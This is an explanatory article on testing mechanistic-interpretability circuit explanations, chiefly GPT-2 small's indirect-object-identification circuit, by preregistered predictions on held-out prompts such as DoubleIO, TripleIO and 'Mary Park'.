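# Testing circuit explanations by held-out prediction

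## What a circuit explanation claims, and why being readable is not enough

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. One of its main products is the circuit explanation, an account in words or a diagram of what a small set of the network's components do and how they jointly produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually find these components by switching parts of the network off and watching what changes, then write an account that fits what they saw. Held-out prediction tests that account by using it to predict how the network will behave on inputs that played no part in writing it, then running the network on those inputs to check.

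The standard example of a circuit explanation comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task they named indirect object identification (IOI). In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) describe the IOI circuit as the most studied language model circuit, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses it to teach circuit analysis.

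### How a transformer picks the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, called a logit. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Mary" is 3.56 higher than the logit for "John", then "Mary" is about 35 times as probable, since e^3.56 is roughly 35.

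GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. For every token in the text, it keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Twelve layers then add to that vector in turn. Each layer contains twelve attention heads and one MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they matter most in a task about matching names across a sentence.

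A head does two things that researchers can study separately. It computes weights over the current and earlier positions by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of those positions. Researchers say the head attends to the positions with large weights. The head then takes information from those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. After the last layer, the model computes its logits from the residual stream at the final token. Researchers name heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

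A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that is proposed to be responsible for a behaviour. Researchers test the proposal by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and checking how the behaviour changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later components may rely on the output's usual average value, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they used zero. They instead used the component's average output over reference prompts with three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". This average preserves information about the grammar of the IOI prompts but removes the information that a name is repeated. An average over ordinary IOI prompts would keep that information, which is a large part of the answer.

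### The IOI explanation

An IOI prompt contains two names. The subject, S, occurs twice (as S1 and S2), and the indirect object, IO, occurs once and is the right answer. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects, using the two names in either order and drawing them from a list of 100 English first names. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small's logit for IO was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for S, and it ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time.

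Their explanation starts from a rule that is enough to solve the task:

1. Find the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

They then assign the work to 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Claimed role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and record where the earlier occurrence was |
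| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S onto the token just after S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and so give a second signal that S is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final token, attend to S2 and steer the name movers' attention away from S |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final token, attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
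| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | As name movers, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying when the name movers are out of action |

In the Mary and John sentence, the duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The previous token heads record at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads at the second "John" read that information. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads collect the result and pass it to the name movers, which then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

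Wang and colleagues found all this by working backwards from the logits. Their main tool, path patching, replaces a head's output with its output on a three-name prompt, but only along one route through the network, which let them measure the head's direct effect on a chosen target. They gathered further evidence for some roles. To check that name movers copy names in general, they simulated each head attending perfectly to a name and checked whether that name was among the top five logits. It was in over 95% of cases for all three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Randomising the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Inverting the position signal instead lowered it to −0.99, which means the wrong name had a higher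 logit than the right one. The model therefore carries out step 2 of the rule mostly by avoiding a position in the sentence, although the step is worded as if the model discards a name.

Other proposed roles are closer to guesses. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers help the model hedge its predictions, but they don't test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

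Wang and colleagues knew that accounts of this kind can mislead, and they proposed three numerical criteria. All three use F, the average logit difference over IOI prompts. F(M) is the value for the full model, and F(C) is the value for the circuit alone, with every head outside it mean-ablated.

*Faithfulness* is the distance between F(M) and F(C). "Interpretability in the Wild" measured a gap of 0.46 out of 3.56, or 13%, and reports that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Miller and colleagues later showed that this figure depends heavily on the ablation method and averages over prompts where the match is poor. Even if the figure is accepted, it doesn't show which heads the model uses, because a smaller version of the circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1.

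*Completeness* concerns whether the circuit is missing parts. Suppose a model runs two identical mechanisms in parallel and either one is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other. Knocking out the included mechanism would make the circuit fail, while the model would still work. Completeness therefore requires that, for every subset K of the circuit, F be about the same for the circuit without K as for the model without K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies. A greedy search for bad cases found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody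 could say what they had in common.

*Minimality* is the reverse check, that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. A head passes if removing it changes the logit difference once some set of other heads has also been removed. Every head passed, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

The paper acknowledges other gaps. The researchers could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, skipped several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time, and did not analyze what the MLPs do. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them except the first brought the logit difference down to −1.1. The task therefore depends on the MLPs in some way that the explanation does not cover.

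### The model, the isolated circuit and the explanation

The "87% faithful" figure measures how closely the isolated circuit matches the full model, not how good the circuit explanation is. The full model is GPT-2 small with everything running. The isolated circuit has the same weights, but with the other heads ablated, and it still takes in a prompt and returns logits. The circuit explanation is a written account made up of the three-step rule, the class names and the diagram, so someone has to read it and work out what it implies to get a prediction from it.

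Faithfulness compares the full model with the isolated circuit, and the calculation doesn't use the verbal explanation. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "duplicate token", or deleting the three-step rule, would leave F(C) at 3.10. The same is true of completeness and minimality, which are calculated from F after heads are added or removed. An unsigned *Case Study* of the IOI circuit similarly distinguishes between showing that head 9.9 belongs to the circuit and showing that it is a name mover. It judges the second claim well supported in this case by the evidence on copying, which is separate from the 87% figure.

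If the isolated circuit matches the full model on new prompts, that is good evidence that the right heads are in the circuit. It doesn't show that the explanation of the circuit is correct, though, because the isolated circuit runs on GPT-2's own weights, with all the MLPs switched on, and can succeed for reasons that nobody has described.

Two explanations of the same circuit, with the same faithfulness score, can imply different experimental results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description of the IOI circuit by the language model GPT-5. The description is fluent and well organised, but it credits the work to Anthropic, when Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also says the S-inhibition heads suppress the subject's logit at the final position. In the original account, those heads disadvantage the subject indirectly, by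 changing where the name movers attend. A charitable reader might take GPT-5's version as shorthand for this, but as written it implies a different result for at least one experiment. Ablating the S-inhibition heads while holding the attention of all later heads fixed should barely move the logits on the original account, but should raise the subject's logit on GPT-5's.

### Why readable accounts go wrong

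This worry predates circuit explanations. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that a vivid graphic can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful to the network. Their main example was saliency maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of an image drove a classifier's decision. Many of these methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. The maps tended to highlight edges, which people find natural to look at, so they looked right even when the weights were random.

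*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects more recent cases. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found statistically significant brain responses. The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. When the model processes 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlate with the reviews' sentiment. A routine statistical correction removes this correlation, but the paper's harder cases remain after such corrections. The paper lists circuit discovery among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of random networks.

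Two readable explanations of the same trained network can also contradict each other, in which case at most one is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams who studied the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

### What held-out prediction adds

Held-out prediction tests the written explanation itself. A tester picks inputs that nobody used to find the circuit or to write or revise the explanation. The tester then uses the explanation as written to predict what the model should do on each input, and records the predictions before running the model. A prediction can be about the model's output or about the effect of an intervention, such as ablating a class of heads. If a prediction fails and an author revises the explanation in response, testing the new version requires new inputs.

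Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the difference in probabilities. The *accuracy* of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability it gives to the data its authors fitted it to. Its *fruitfulness* is P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to data they had no access to at the time. They rate circuit explanations high on accuracy and low on fruitfulness. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) similarly complain, in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, that interpretability researchers often predict the effects of interventions on a network's internals but rarely predict its outputs on unseen inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims are mere description unless they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

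Testing an explanation on new inputs is not enough. If a reader of the IOI explanation predicts that the model will output the unrepeated name on a thousand new prompts from the original 15 templates, about 993 predictions will be correct. Anyone who reads English could make the same predictions without knowing anything about the model's internals. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent when it is absent, and this test would almost never reveal it.

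An explanation is predictive if it rules out outcomes that could have occurred on inputs its authors had not seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this ruling out precision. A more precise explanation can score better than a vague one, but it risks scoring much worse. For example, an explanation that gives each of two names a probability of one half gets a log score of −0.69 on every prompt, whichever name the model answers. One that gives "Mary" 99% gets −0.01 if the model answers "Mary" and −4.6 if it answers "John". Because the second explanation can be badly wrong, its successes count as evidence for it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says researchers should set the numerical threshold for success before the analysis, since they could otherwise replace a failed claim with a weaker one that passes, without saying so.

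Vague claims can often be made testable. Leavitt and Morcos start with the claim that feature-selective neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function, which no result could contradict. They revise it in stages until it predicts that ablating neurons selective for, say, curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also give a rival hypothesis that makes a different prediction.

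The same can be done for a role label. "Head 9.9 keeps track of the people in the sentence" is easy to read but makes no testable prediction. It fits a head that attends to Mary or to John, raises or lowers a name's logit, and matters a great deal or not at all under ablation. A more specific label, "from the final token, head 9.9 raises the logit of whichever name it attends to", can be tested on a sentence with names from outside the original list of 100. If the head attends to a name and its output does not raise that name's logit, the label is wrong.

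The three-step rule also forbids some outputs. If one name occurs twice and the other once, the model should not output the repeated name. It is less obvious what the rule forbids when both names occur twice, as they do in some of the prompts Wang and colleagues built.

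## Writing down what the explanation predicts: the case of repeated names

Researchers have to work out what the three-step rule implies when both names occur twice, and they should do so before they know how the model behaves. Otherwise, they will tend to interpret the rule to fit the result.

Other sciences formalise this as preregistration, in which researchers publish their predictions and plans before running any experiments. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, argues that preregistration lets reviewers distinguish predictions from "postdictions", accounts fitted to a result the researcher already knows. AI venues did not require preregistration when the paper appeared.

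Some interpretability researchers do write down their predictions before looking at the results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) is a study of the geometry of a language model's internal features. Its author fixed the hypotheses, the decision rule, the analysis and the smallest effect that would matter before inspecting the measurements. The author also chose the text passages without reference to outcomes, and released the project's full version history, including one revision to the plan, so readers can check that the predictions came first.

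### What goes on the prediction sheet

A circuit explanation has to be translated into predictions before anyone can preregister it. The sheet should start with the scope, meaning the inputs the explanation is supposed to cover. For the IOI explanation, these are prompts like those Wang and colleagues generated from their templates, in which one first name occurs twice and another occurs once. The person named twice is giving or saying something to the other, and the text stops at "to".

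The three-step rule is worded without this restriction. It covers all previous names "in the sentence". Here "sentence" has to mean the whole prompt, because in nine of the 15 templates a full stop separates the last clause from the place where the two names first appear.

The sheet also needs an input-output rule that two people would apply in the same way. The IOI paper contains two candidates, the three-step rule and a simpler algorithm in the introduction that predicts whichever of the two names isn't the subject of the last clause. The two rules agree on every prompt from the templates, so the model's outputs on those prompts can't be evidence for one over the other. The rules give different results when both names occur twice.

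Each claim about a component should specify a position and a direction, as the more specific label for head 9.9 does. Next to each prediction, the tester writes down a result that would count against it, with a number if possible. "The logit difference will fall" is a weak prediction if a fall of 0.01 would satisfy it.

Some questions will have no answer in the explanation. The tester should write "no prediction" beside them and leave the entry alone once the results are in. If the explanation gets credit for whatever happens in its gaps, it can't fail there. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a criterion that helps to show what is wrong with filling gaps afterwards. They call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

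log P(x_T | E) − k(E),

where the first term is the log of the explanation's accuracy and k(E) is its complexity. Small edits to such an explanation either make it fit worse or add more complexity than the better fit is worth. If a rule fails on prompts with two repeated names and its author adds an exception for them, the new rule fits those prompts because the author has already seen the answers.

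### Applying the rule by hand

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses two kinds of prompt that break the rule's assumption that only one name repeats. The DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object a second time, as in "... Mary was happy. John gave a drink to". The TripleIO prompts mention her a third time. The right answer to both is still "Mary".

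On DoubleIO, the rule runs as follows:

1. Find the names that have occurred so far (Mary, John, Mary, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (Mary and John).
3. Output the name that is left (there isn't one).

TripleIO prompts contain "Mary" three times and "John" twice, so the rule again discards both and has nothing to output. Nainani and colleagues instead read the rule as suppressing the most frequent name. Under that reading, DoubleIO gives a tie, and on TripleIO the rule discards "Mary" and outputs "John", the wrong name.

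| Rule | Standard IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discard every repeated name (as written) | Mary | No name left | No name left |
| Discard the most frequent name | Mary | Tie | John |
| Output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause | Mary | Mary | Mary |

A tester should score the rule as written and list the other two as rivals. The original explanation doesn't imply that a name's third occurrence matters more than its second, so the most-frequent-name reading adds to it.

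"No name left" is awkward to score, because GPT-2 small always assigns a logit to every token. It could mean that the model gives low probability to both names, or that it has no preference between them. The second translation has some support in the circuit analysis. When Wang and colleagues manipulated the two signals that the S-inhibition heads carry, they found that they could approximate the logit difference as

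2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal).

Each signal is 1 when it steers the name movers away from S and −1 when it steers them away from IO. The name signal is 0 when it concerns an unrelated name. The formula has no constant term, so if the signals about Mary and John cancelled out, the predicted logit difference would be zero. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments only set the position signal to 1 or −1, but it gives a numerical prediction where there was none.

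The same exercise works for the separate classes of heads. A sheet for DoubleIO might look like this:

| Part | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "Mary", attend to the first "Mary" | No more attention to the first "Mary" than when a new name replaces the second |
| S-inhibition heads | At the final token, attend to the second "John". No prediction about the second "Mary" | Little attention to the second "John" |
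| Name movers | Raise the logit of whichever name they attend to | Strong attention to a name without a rise in its logit |
| Whole model | No preference between the names | A mean logit difference more than, say, 0.5 from zero |

The missing prediction about the S-inhibition heads matters most. These heads might attend to any name that the duplicate token heads have marked as a repeat, which would include both "Mary" and "John". Or they might attend to the subject of the last clause, in which case the extra "Mary" would make little difference. The written account of the heads allows either outcome, so the whole-model prediction depends on taking step 2 of the rule literally.

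This sheet is a reconstruction, because the results for prompts of this kind are public. Testing the rule today would require different prompts.

### The original adversarial test

Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test themselves. They reasoned that if the model distinguishes IO from S by detecting duplicates, duplicating IO should disrupt this. They inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and the final clause. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about the subject, so S occurred three times and IO once.

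| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Probability of IO | S ranked above IO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard IOI | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The prediction was right in direction. The control makes this fairly good evidence for duplicate detection, because it rules out two simple alternatives. If any extra sentence disrupted the model's answer, the sentence about S would have done so too. If repeating a name simply made the model more likely to output it, the extra "Mary" and the extra "John" would each have helped the name they repeated. Both had the opposite effect, though the effect of the extra "John" was small.

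The control also bears on the idea that the model suppresses whichever name is most frequent. A third mention of S raised the logit difference by only 0.09, so there is little sign that suppression grows with the number of mentions.

The rule as written does less well. With both names discarded, it gives no reason to prefer IO, but the model still ranked IO above S on about 77% of the prompts and gave IO an average probability of 36%. So both translations of "no name left" fail. The paper avoids this problem because it tests only whether duplicating IO does harm, without predicting how much. Either a fall of 0.5 in the logit difference or a complete reversal would have satisfied that prediction.

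Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also observed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second occurrence of IO as well as to S2, and they rightly describe this pattern as beyond their analysis. The observation suggests how the explanation might be extended, but the original explanation didn't predict it.

### What happened on DoubleIO and TripleIO

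Nainani and colleagues used 200 prompts for each variant. They measured the logit difference in the full model and in the isolated circuit, with the components outside it ablated.

| Prompts | Full model | Isolated circuit | Circuit as a share of model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model doesn't follow any of the three rules. A logit difference of 2.118 makes "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John", whereas the rule as written implies that they are equally probable. On TripleIO, discarding the most frequent name would give "John", but the average logit difference still favours "Mary". The last-clause rule predicts the right name in both cases, but it doesn't explain why the logit difference falls by nearly two thirds as extra mentions are added.

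Repeating a name seems to have a graded effect on the model. Extra mentions of "Mary" count against "Mary", but not enough to cancel the evidence against "John". None of the three rules contains a quantity that could vary in this way.

The size of the effect also depends on the wording. One extra mention of IO produced a drop of 2.32 in the original adversarial test and 1.37 on DoubleIO. The two experiments used different sentences, but the rule doesn't distinguish between them because it depends only on which names repeat. (The earlier prompts mention IO only twice, so their figure of 1.23 shouldn't be matched with the 1.227 for TripleIO.)

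### How ablation supplies the answer

The isolated circuit favours "Mary" about as strongly on TripleIO as on standard prompts, whereas the full model favours it much less on TripleIO. Nainani and colleagues trace this difference to a mechanism they call S2 Hacking.

It arises because a circuit of this kind specifies where each head operates as well as which heads to include. Wang and colleagues treat a node as a pair made up of a head and a token position. They keep the duplicate token heads and induction heads at S2, the second "John", and ablate the same heads everywhere else. On standard IOI prompts this costs little, since S2 is the only position where a name repeats. On DoubleIO it changes the computation:

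1. When the full model processes the second "Mary", its duplicate token heads can record that "Mary" is a repeat. The isolated circuit doesn't include those heads at that position, so ablation removes the record.
2. At the second "John", the circuit does include the heads, and the record that "John" is a repeat survives.
3. At the final "to", the full model's S-inhibition heads can pick up information about both repeats. In the isolated circuit, only the second "John" still carries a duplicate signal.
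4. The S-inhibition heads therefore steer the name movers away from "John" alone, and the name movers copy "Mary".

The researchers who chose to keep the S2 position already knew which name the model was supposed to discard. On standard prompts this doesn't matter, because the duplicate token heads could have found the same name without help. DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts have two repeated names, so the model has to identify which one to avoid, but the ablation already makes that selection by keeping S2.

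This is why the isolated circuit matches neither the model nor the written explanation. The written rule leaves no name to predict, the model leans towards "Mary" with reduced confidence, and the isolated circuit picks "Mary" almost as if the extra sentences weren't there. A tester who used the isolated circuit in place of the explanation would record a confident prediction of "Mary" on TripleIO, which doesn't follow from the three steps. A prediction sheet should have one column for what the written explanation implies and another for what the isolated circuit returns.

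The percentages in the table can mislead for a similar reason. 259% looks like an improvement on 90% if the aim is to perform the task, but it is a much worse result for describing GPT-2 small, because the gap between circuit and model has grown from about 0.37 to 1.95.

### The circuit can generalise when the rule doesn't

Nainani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well. Part of their evidence comes from a new circuit search on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, which found the original heads with extra connections from the added mentions of "Mary". GPT-2 small apparently handles the new prompts with the same parts it uses for standard ones.

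That result is about which components the model uses, and it's compatible with the failure of the rule. A set of heads can take part in a computation on many kinds of prompt even if the published description of that computation holds on only one kind.

The high scores of the original isolated circuit are weaker evidence than the reuse of heads. If ablation supplies the answer, those scores don't show that the circuit could compute it. The enlarged circuits avoid part of this problem by including the added mentions of "Mary", but the researchers found them using DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, so those prompts are no longer held out for any explanation based on these circuits.

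### "Mary Park"

An informal experiment posted online in August 2026 repeated the name less prominently. It used prompts such as "Later, John and Mary went to ___ Park. John gave a drink to" and filled the blank with either "Mary" or a neutral word such as "Cedar". The two prompts in each pair were otherwise identical. Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 pairs of prompts.

"Mary Park" lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.23, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred IO to S went from 95.4% to 94.5%, a difference of about one prompt. The fall in the logit difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0024), but the p-value somewhat overstates the evidence because the test treats the pairs as independent even though they share templates and names. The effect also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If the differences are roughly bell-shaped, the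 logit difference rose in about four pairs out of ten.

The rule as written makes the same prediction here as on DoubleIO, because both names occur twice. It fails by more. The author also looked at where the heads attended, and this helps to show which part of the explanation goes wrong:

- The duplicate token heads responded to the extra "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject. They put an average of 0.53 to 0.57 of their attention on the earlier "Mary", against almost none in the "Cedar Park" prompts.
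- The S-inhibition heads mostly stayed on the second "John". One of them didn't move at all, and two shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" but still preferred "John" on average.
- The name movers still attended mostly to the indirect object.

The heads detected the repeat, but little inhibition followed. The role label "duplicate token head" passes this test, but step 2 of the rule fails because it treats detecting a repeat and discarding the name as one operation.

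The author points out that the experiment involved no patching. Attention weights show where a head reads from but not what effect its output has, so the duplicate token heads may still write a weaker or different signal for "Mary Park", or some other component may cancel it. The author also worried about having misread the original explanation's predictions and asked readers about it. This worry is reasonable when the explanation doesn't state what should happen in this case.

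Perhaps the S-inhibition heads attend only to repeated names that are grammatical subjects. Mary is the subject in "Mary was happy", while in "Mary Park" her name is part of a place name, so this would fit the larger effect of the inserted sentences and the small effect of "Mary Park". Because this is a new hypothesis, made up after seeing the results, a fair test would need prompts in which "Mary" is, say, the object of the inserted sentence, with the predicted logit difference written down first.

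### Was the rule meant for these prompts?

Defenders of the original explanation can reply that none of this counts against it. Wang and colleagues offered the three steps as an algorithm sufficient for the IOI task and defined that task through their templates, none of which repeats both names.

This defence has a reasonable basis in how researchers define the behaviour they are explaining. *Causal scrubbing*, which describes a method from Redwood Research for testing explanations, treats a behaviour as the average of a measured quantity over a particular distribution of inputs. On that view, the distribution is part of the hypothesis, so an explanation of GPT-2 small's behaviour on standard IOI prompts is not an explanation of its behaviour on DoubleIO.

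The defence works only if the scope appears alongside the rule. Summaries and diagrams usually show the three steps without the templates, so readers will naturally take them as a description of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects in general. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is common. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One recurring pattern was generalising from a single distribution of prompts. Their count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely, so it measures how papers are worded more than whether their findings are wrong. They recommend that researchers state the conditions under which a conclusion should carry over to new cases.

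Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, similarly want papers to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. One assumption of the three-step rule is that exactly one name repeats, and for other cases it could be enough to write "no prediction". In their audit of ten papers, Lin and Liu judged that the IOI paper partially discussed its assumptions but included no falsifiability test. A single coder made these judgements, and the one about falsifiability seems harsh, since the adversarial prompts could easily have shown that duplicating IO had no effect.

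If the rule covers only prompts in which one name occurs twice and the other once, DoubleIO, TripleIO and "Mary Park" do not refute it. But any reader of English could make the same predictions about the remaining prompts, so support for the explanation has to come from predictions about components.

Those predictions can apply more widely than the rule. Wang and colleagues tested the duplicate token heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, measuring attention from each token to its earlier occurrence. Heads 3.0 and 0.1 were among the three highest-scoring heads in the model. Head 0.10, also labeled a duplicate token head, did not stand out, and on ordinary text it attended to earlier occurrences mainly when the repeated token was a name. A careful prediction sheet would therefore apply the predictions for heads 3.0 and 0.1 to repeated tokens in general, limit those for head 0.10 to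 repeated names, and limit the three-step rule to prompts in which only one name repeats.

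## Choosing inputs that the explanation was not built on

A prediction sheet fixes what an explanation covers, but the tester still has to choose the prompts. Putting new names into the original 15 templates makes the test too easy.

### From new names to ordinary text

Held-out inputs range from near copies of the discovery prompts to text that nobody wrote for an experiment.

| Kind of input | IOI example | What a pass supports |
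| --- | --- | --- |
| New names, same template | "When Diana and Oscar went to the store, Oscar gave a drink to" | The explanation isn't tied to the original list of names |
| Swapped name order | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | It doesn't depend on which name comes first |
| New wording | "Since Mary and John shared an office, John lent a stapler to" | It doesn't depend on phrases from the original templates |
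| Changed structure | "After Alice, Tom and Ruth arrived at the park, Tom and Alice threw a ball to" | The rule holds on prompts where rival rules can give other answers |
| Prompts from a search for failures | Whichever prompts in a large pool fit the explanation worst | Its worst errors in that pool are tolerable |
| Corpus text | A sentence from a novel or a news story | It describes what the model does in ordinary use |

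Whether a prompt is new depends on which prompts the researchers used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues used both name orders, so swapping the names doesn't test their explanation on anything new. It would if they had used only one order.

On the harder three-person prompt, the three-step rule discards "Tom" and "Alice" and predicts "Ruth" every time. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that GPT-2 small answers only 60.8% of such prompts correctly, against about 99% of standard ones. A prediction sheet that limits the rule to prompts with one repeated name avoids this failure but covers fewer prompts.

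### Early evidence of divergence

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on controlled data, such as strings of balanced brackets, and then simplified the models' internal representations with standard tools such as clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs like the training data, but less well on systematically different ones. Sometimes only the original model handled the new inputs well, and sometimes the simplified version did better, as the isolated IOI circuit later did on TripleIO.

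In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) took three published circuits, including the IOI circuit, and measured how far each isolated circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's. They then examined the inputs with the largest gaps. The IOI circuit diverged from the model even on harmless prompts from the original task, a failure that an average such as "87% faithful" can hide.

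Later work shows that the choice of measure affects which prompts such a search finds. Many faithfulness scores divide the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so they become very large when the model's effect is close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies this in subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses a singular or plural verb to match a noun. It measures unfaithfulness as the ratio's distance from 1. For one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 when more connections were allowed.

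On prompts with extreme scores, the model itself usually had little preference between the verbs, and the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller. A search that ranks prompts by the ratio will therefore collect cases with hardly any behaviour to explain. Ranking by the raw gap avoids this, as does the measure uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used, because it compares probabilities without dividing by the size of an effect.

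A search can show that failures exist, but it can't show how common they are. For that the tester needs a random sample.

### How much circuits vary with the prompt

If a model handles every version of a task the same way, an explanation based on a few templates has a good chance of covering the others. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on whether models do this. Most use software that scores every connection, or edge, between components and keeps the most important ones. They compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of edges they share divided by the total number of distinct edges across the two.

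Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups.

In one case, Wu and colleagues also tested a circuit on a prompt it was not built for. They took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and ran it on "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but with this circuit the wrong form led by 22 points. The reverse swap worked fairly well. On the senators prompt, the circuit for "The teachers the parent" gave the right form a lead of 26 points, against the full model's 35. Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit covering a whole task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endlessly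 many ways. They report template-dependent circuits for IOI too, but that evidence is weaker because even with about 20% of GPT-2 small's edges, their IOI circuits didn't reach the level of faithfulness they required elsewhere.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also work with one prompt at a time. Their method runs the model once and traces which earlier components wrote the information, or "signal", that made each head attend where it did. They traced IOI prompts with 15 wordings in both name orders. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clusters, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording.

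Name mover head 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's clusters but receives different signals in each. When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the indirect object comes first, this can't work, and head 9.9 relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the model uses position more than the name itself.

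The descriptions of the signals are tentative because a language model wrote them. For GPT-2 small, 63% of them passed a statistical test of whether they fit their signal's strongest examples better than they fit random text.

Franco and colleagues argue that the circuit for a single prompt is a viable unit of analysis. They don't test whether the circuit for one name order also works on prompts with the other.

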